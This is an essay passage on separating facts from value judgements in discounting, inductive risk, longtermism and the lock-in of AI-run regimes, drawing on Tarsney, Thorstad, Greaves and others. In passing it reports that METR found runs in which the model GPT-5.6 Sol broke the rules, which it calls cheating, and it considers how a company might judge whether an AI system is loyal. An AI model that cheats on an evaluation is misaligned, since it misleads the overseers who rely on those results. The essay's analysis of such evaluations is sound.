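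These two people will make the same choices about year 1,000 as long as neither learns anything new. But if a new defence against pandemics halves the yearly risk of extinction to 0.05%, the first person should raise their weight for year 1,000 to 61%, while the second has no reason to change theirs. The extinction rate is therefore an evidential question, and the preference for the present, which economists call pure time preference, is a value judgement.

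Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, reject pure time preference. They accept that a pound today is worth more than a pound in ten years, since people will probably be richer by then and an extra pound will do less for them. But they argue that pain matters just as much when it happens later. In their example, you can save either one person from torture in 10 years or two people from torture in 100 years, and they think it is clear that you should save the two.

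Many people who discount the future could agree. Someone who cares 0.1% less about each successive year would also save the two. Only someone whose rate is above about 0.77% a year would save the one, because at that rate the extra 90 years halve the weight of the later suffering. The example is therefore a good argument against high rates, but it doesn't show that the right rate is exactly zero, and even a tiny rate matters a great deal over very long periods.

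Economists disagree about pure time preference. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed about 200 experts on the long-term discount rate for public projects, asking separately about pure time preference, future economic growth and how much less an extra pound is worth to richer people. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5% a year, and the mean was 1.1%. In the torture example, an economist would save the two people at the median rate but the single person at the mean rate.

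The experts agreed more on the overall rate. The median recommendation was 2% a year, and more than three-quarters of them found that acceptable. But one expert might reach 2% by expecting high growth, and another by caring less about the future for its own sake. Evidence that growth will be slower should change the first expert's rate but not the second's.

Even without any preference for the present, the evidential part of discounting can greatly reduce the importance of the far future. Greaves and colleagues estimate an average of at least 100 trillion future people, assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for another billion years with 10 billion people living in each century. A constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year would instead give an average of only ten more centuries and 100 billion people, a thousand times fewer. Readers who share all their values could therefore still reject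 their estimate.

### The Denver bullet dispute

In the 1970s the psychologist Kenneth Hammond tried separating facts from values in a real political dispute. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) lists this separation among the issues his public policy work drew attention to. The Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which expand on impact, because they thought their existing bullets did not stop attackers reliably. Opponents said the new bullets would cause terrible injuries. Each side had its own ballistics experts, and the argument had turned into a contest over which bullet was better.

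In *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), Hammond and Leonard Adelman described asking city council members and others involved how much weight to give three things: how well a bullet stops an attacker, how badly it injures the person it hits, and how much danger it poses to bystanders. A separate panel of firearms and medical experts, which did not choose the weights, rated about 80 bullets on each of the three.

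Combining the ratings with equal weights identified a bullet that neither side had considered. The experts judged that it stopped attackers better than the existing bullet and was less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. The council accepted it. Much of the dispute had rested on an evidential assumption, that a bullet could stop people better only by injuring them more.

The method could help with lock-in. Researchers could estimate how policies such as an international treaty or limits on who can buy AI chips would affect the chances of dictatorship, war and economic stagnation. Elected representatives could then decide how much each outcome matters. But Hammond and Adelman had some advantages, since experts could compare real bullets and one bullet turned out to be better than the old one in every respect. Nobody can test a treaty on AGI in a laboratory, and a policy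 that makes dictatorship less likely may well make war more likely. Even in Denver, someone had to choose which three things to rate, and that choice was partly a value judgement.

### When is the evidence good enough?

In the 1960s and 1970s, some scientists proposed a "science court", where expert judges would rule on disputed facts and leave values to politicians. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, imagines opponents of apple juice arguing before such a court that drinking five gallons a year is harmful. He points out that showing something has no effect is very hard. If the judges waited for certainty, they would never rule in the juice's favour, so at some point they would have to decide they had seen enough evidence.

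The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must make a value judgement when they decide whether to accept a claim. Evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so they have to decide how strong it must be, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. They should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

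Suppose a company has to decide whether to accept that an AI system is loyal. If trusting a disloyal system would be 99 times as bad as rejecting a loyal one, the company should accept the claim only if its probability is above 99%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, a probability above 50% would be enough. Two companies with the same test results and the same 95% probability could therefore make opposite decisions about whether to accept the claim.

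Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject claims. They can report the probability and let other people decide what to do with it. In the threshold calculation, researchers would supply $p$, and politicians or the public would supply $C$ and $L$. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has still accepted the claim that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a further claim about that confidence.

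In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas made the problem harder to avoid by arguing that scientists make choices that risk error long before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, pathologists sometimes disagreed about whether a slide of rat liver showed a tumour. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does, so a probability calculated from the slides already depends on that choice.

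METR faced a similar choice over how to count the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules. Being most worried about missing a dangerous ability is a reason to count them as successes, while being more worried about false alarms is a reason not to.

Gregor Betz defended separating facts from values in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can avoid these value judgements by hedging their claims, stating uncertainty openly until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. They could give a range instead of a single number, or report the result for each way of treating the borderline cases. METR hedged in this way when it warned that its estimate depended on how it treated the cheating.

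Hedging works well when there are only a few such choices. Ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 versions of the result, too many for anyone to read. A range wide enough to be beyond doubt can also be useless. "Between 0.01% and 60%" may be a safe statement about the chance of lock-in, but it doesn't help anyone with a threshold of 2%. Somebody has to decide when a narrower range is safe enough to publish.

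Rudner and Douglas are right that researchers cannot keep values entirely out of their work. Values can reasonably affect how much evidence a researcher demands or which mistake they try harder to avoid, but they are no reason to believe that a claim is true.

### Values in the study of existential risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that research on existential risk involves value judgements from the start. They call the field's most influential approach "techno-utopian" and say it combines the hope that technology will transform humanity with the view that people should maximise total welfare over the very long run. They think few people share this outlook and that the field should study extinction separately from the ethics of what the future should be like.

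The criticism that estimates of existential risk mix value judgements with evidence is strongest when applied to definitions. Some researchers define an existential catastrophe as anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Suppose there is a 6% chance of extinction this century and a 4% chance that people settle permanently into a comfortable life on Earth with little new technology. Someone who thinks humanity ought to spread through the galaxy could put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10%. Someone who would be happy with the comfortable life would say 6%. They agree on how likely each outcome is, but a survey would record them as disagreeing about the probability of existential catastrophe.

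The uncertainty definition of lock-in avoids this problem because it covers both good and bad outcomes. The adversarial collaboration's definition mostly avoids it too, because a collapse in population or output can be measured. "Disempowerment of the human species" in the AI Impacts question is harder to define without deciding what kinds of power people should have.

The criticism is weaker as an argument that the field's estimates are wrong. A doctor who hates cancer can still count cancer cases accurately. But values affect which risks researchers study and therefore where evidence exists. If most of the money comes from people who worry about rogue AI, researchers will do more careful work on rogue AI than on risks such as gradual changes in the law that make a government impossible to remove.

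Toxicologists have had a similar argument. Pelley (2014), in *Science and Policy*, reports that 18 scientists attacked the reasoning in a European Commission review of chemicals that interfere with hormones. More than 70 researchers responded, some of them calling for a clearer separation between science and policy. A later commentary argued that value judgements inevitably influence research and that scientists should declare theirs. Such declarations would help readers of research on lock-in, though they wouldn't show how much the results would change under different values.

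### Does the size of the future outweigh its unpredictability?

Longtermism is the view that what people should do now depends mainly on how it affects the very long-run future. One objection is that nobody can predict those effects. The future might be so large that even a tiny chance of improving it matters more than anything else, or so unpredictable that such chances are not worth pursuing. Tarsney built two models to test whether the future's size outweighs its unpredictability.

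Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing existential catastrophe would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists 1,000 years from now, when his far future begins. He assumes that if humanity devoted all its work to survival for those 1,000 years, it could raise the chance by at least one percentage point. The $1 million pays for about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by $2\times10^{-14}$. He calls this figure very conservative, and another estimate he cites implies a figure millions of times larger.

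The benefit does not last forever. If civilisation survives because of the money but destroys itself 5,000 years later, the money makes no further difference. The money also stops mattering if civilisation would have died out without it but another intelligent species would have replaced it. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events and assumes they happen at a constant rate of $r$ per year. The chance that the benefit remains after $t$ years is therefore $e^{-rt}$, so $r$ acts just like a discount rate.

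In the simpler model, people stay on Earth, where they enjoy 6 billion years' worth of healthy life every year. Multiplying this by $2\times10^{-14}$ gives an average benefit of 0.00012 healthy years for each year the effect lasts. Since the effect lasts $1/r$ years on average, the money does more good than public health only if

$$\frac{0.00012}{r}>10{,}000.$$

The rate must therefore be below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. This is very demanding, because it means the effect must last more than 80 million years on average.

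In the other model, people settle space at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they can reach grows roughly with the cube of time, and Tarsney assumes that each star supports 300 million people. The threshold rate is now 0.0135% a year, so the effect needs to last only about 7,400 years on average. Reducing the rate from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000 makes the expected benefit 10,000 times larger.

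Sorting the parts of the models shows which disagreements evidence could settle:

| Part of the models | Tarsney's assumption | Fact or value? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of $1 million on the chance of survival | $2\times10^{-14}$ | Fact |
| Rate of nullifying events | A wide range | Fact, once people agree what counts |
| Speed of space settlement and number of stars | A tenth of the speed of light; known star counts | Fact |
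| Number of people and how well they live | Similar to today on Earth; 300 million per star | Mostly fact |
| Importance of each healthy year | The same whoever has it and whenever | Value |
| Rule for choosing | Highest expected value | Value |

The rate of nullifying events depends on values as well as facts. If another species built a civilisation after humans died out, that would cancel the benefit of preventing human extinction only for someone who thinks its civilisation would be as good as ours. Someone who cares specifically about humans would count fewer events as nullifying and use a lower rate.

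How bad extinction would be also depends on values. Greaves and colleagues note that on some moral views it is good to improve people's lives but not to create more people with good lives, so extinction might not be so bad. They argue that people with those views should still care about the long run because AI might shape it in other ways. If so, preventing a terrible permanent regime appeals to a wider range of moral views than preventing extinction. But different regimes would lead to different people being born, so it is unclear whom a better regime would benefit.

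### Applying the model to lock-in

Tarsney suspects that changes to values and institutions would usually have a higher rate of nullifying events than changes to the risk of extinction. For example, a later government can repeal a good law, or might have passed the same law anyway. If AGI could make institutions last for millions of years, the rate for institutions could stop being higher, and influencing them early would become much more valuable. The value of preventing lock-in therefore depends heavily on whether AGI could make institutions last that long.

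How long the benefit of preventing lock-in lasts also depends on how long the society would then stay open, which people discuss much less. Suppose a locked-in regime would never end, but an open society has a 0.1% chance each year of falling into the same kind of regime. Preventing the regime today would then add only 1,000 years of openness on average. Prevention can make a difference for millions of years only if both the regime and the open society would last that long.

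If society will almost certainly enter some stable state eventually, preventing lock-in now would probably only delay it. This is a problem for anyone who accepts that premise and also argues that prevention would have effects for millions of years. They can reply that a delay might lead to a better stable state, because people would have more time to work out what they want. That may be true, but it is a further evidential claim, and the value of prevention then depends on how much the extra time improves the outcome.

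### Tiny probabilities

Tarsney's results become much more favourable to longtermism when he allows for uncertainty about his assumptions. Suppose there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will settle space and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate of nullifying events is as low as one in a million a year. The expected benefit of the $1 million is then at least 47 times that of public health, however unfavourable the other cases are.

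Almost all of that benefit comes from a scenario with a probability of one in a million, in which the money has a 2 in 100 trillion chance of making any difference. Tarsney calls reliance on such numbers "Pascalian fanaticism", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward is worth a great deal. Two people could accept every number and moral assumption in the model, and one might still refuse to give up a near-certain benefit for so small a chance. More data would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about how to treat risk.

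Evidence has some bearing on the tiny probabilities themselves. Tarsney also considers a one-in-a-million chance that each star could support vast numbers of simulated people, and at least a 1 in 100 chance of settling space at 80% of the speed of light. A reviewer of his paper thought such probabilities might be as low as $10^{-1000}$. Tarsney considers this overconfident, and it seems impossible to justify that much certainty about future technology. But we have no data set for calculating the right figure, and the result of the calculation can depend on that figure.

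### Thorstad's objections

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) gives three reasons why long-term benefits may seldom outweigh short-term ones. These reasons are mostly about facts, so someone who shares all of Tarsney's values could accept them.

First, large long-term effects may be too improbable to matter much on average. Suppose each tenfold increase in the size of an effect makes it 20 times less likely. Larger effects then contribute less to the average, and we can safely ignore the largest ones. If a tenfold increase makes an effect only five times less likely, the largest effects dominate the average. Thorstad thinks the probabilities usually fall quickly. He points out that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, and that decades after the bombing of Vietnam, researchers found no significant economic differences between the most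 and least heavily bombed areas.

These examples support his view of ordinary events, but they are weaker evidence about AGI. A city can recover from a bomb because people return and rebuild it, but a regime run by AI systems might stop people from rebuilding what it destroyed.

Thorstad also argues that possible good and bad effects tend to cancel out. A driver might accidentally kill the future founder of a world government, but might equally kill the founder's main opponent. Because there is so little evidence about the long run, he thinks people should usually give similar probabilities to good and bad effects of similar size. In Tarsney's calculation, if the $1 million were almost as likely to raise the risk of extinction as to lower it, its net effect on the chance of survival might be 100 times smaller. The expected benefit would then fall from 47 times that of public health to about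 half that of public health.

His remaining objection is that people can choose only among options they know about. There may be 17 children whose treatment for blindness, on exactly the right days, would greatly improve the course of history. Nobody could find them, so their existence doesn't help a donor choosing between a few charities. Similarly, there could be a sequence of laws and treaties that would reliably prevent lock-in, but until someone thinks of it, governments have to choose among the policies they know.

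Thorstad accepts that the three objections do not apply to some actions, such as the Spaceguard Survey, which found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. They do not apply here because extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and governments knew what to pay for. He assumes that an asteroid of this size hits Earth once every 600,000 years, that an undetected one would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that at least 10 trillion people will live in the future. He estimates that the survey cost about $7 per expected future life saved.

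That figure seems to be a mistake, because it leaves out the chance of an impact. Multiplying all of Thorstad's numbers gives about 1,700 expected lives for the next century, or roughly $42,000 per life, while a very good health charity can save a life for several thousand dollars. With the 100 trillion future people that Greaves and colleagues estimate, the cost would be about $4,200 per life, close to the charity's. The survey could still be a bargain, since some estimates of the future population are far higher, but the case is much less clear than Thorstad suggests.

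Preventing lock-in lacks most of the advantages of finding asteroids, since researchers have no equivalent of an orbit to calculate and few policies to compare. But if the premise about persistence is right, it shares the most important advantage, because a locked-in regime would be nearly as permanent as extinction.

### Cluelessness

Hilary Greaves asks in *Cluelessness* (2016) whether people can ever know which of their actions are best when they know so little about the long-run effects. Helping someone across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which may eventually change who meets whom and which children are born. But there is no reason to expect these effects to be good rather than bad, so Greaves thinks people can reasonably treat them as cancelling out. According to Thorstad, she warns against exaggerating how clueless people are about everyday decisions.

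Giving out mosquito nets saves children's lives and also affects population growth, which could help or harm a country in the long run. Someone can list arguments in each direction but have no good way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and Thorstad's argument about effects cancelling out doesn't remove it, because there is no reason to think the opposing effects are equal.

Many policies against lock-in could either help or do harm. Giving several countries access to powerful AI might prevent any one of them from taking control, but might also make war more likely. Banning certain AI systems could stop a dictator from using them, or leave them only to dictators who ignore the ban. Which effects these policies would have is an evidential question, because more data on arms races or treaties would help answer it, though the evidence may never support a precise answer.

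Suppose the evidence supports any probability of lock-in from 0.5% to 20%, with no good reason to prefer one figure over another. Someone who would act only if the probability were at least 2% cannot tell whether to act. One person might act because the probability could be as high as 20%, while another might refuse to act until the evidence rules out figures below 2%. Better evidence could narrow the range and end their disagreement, but until it does, choosing whether to act is a value judgement about how cautious to be.
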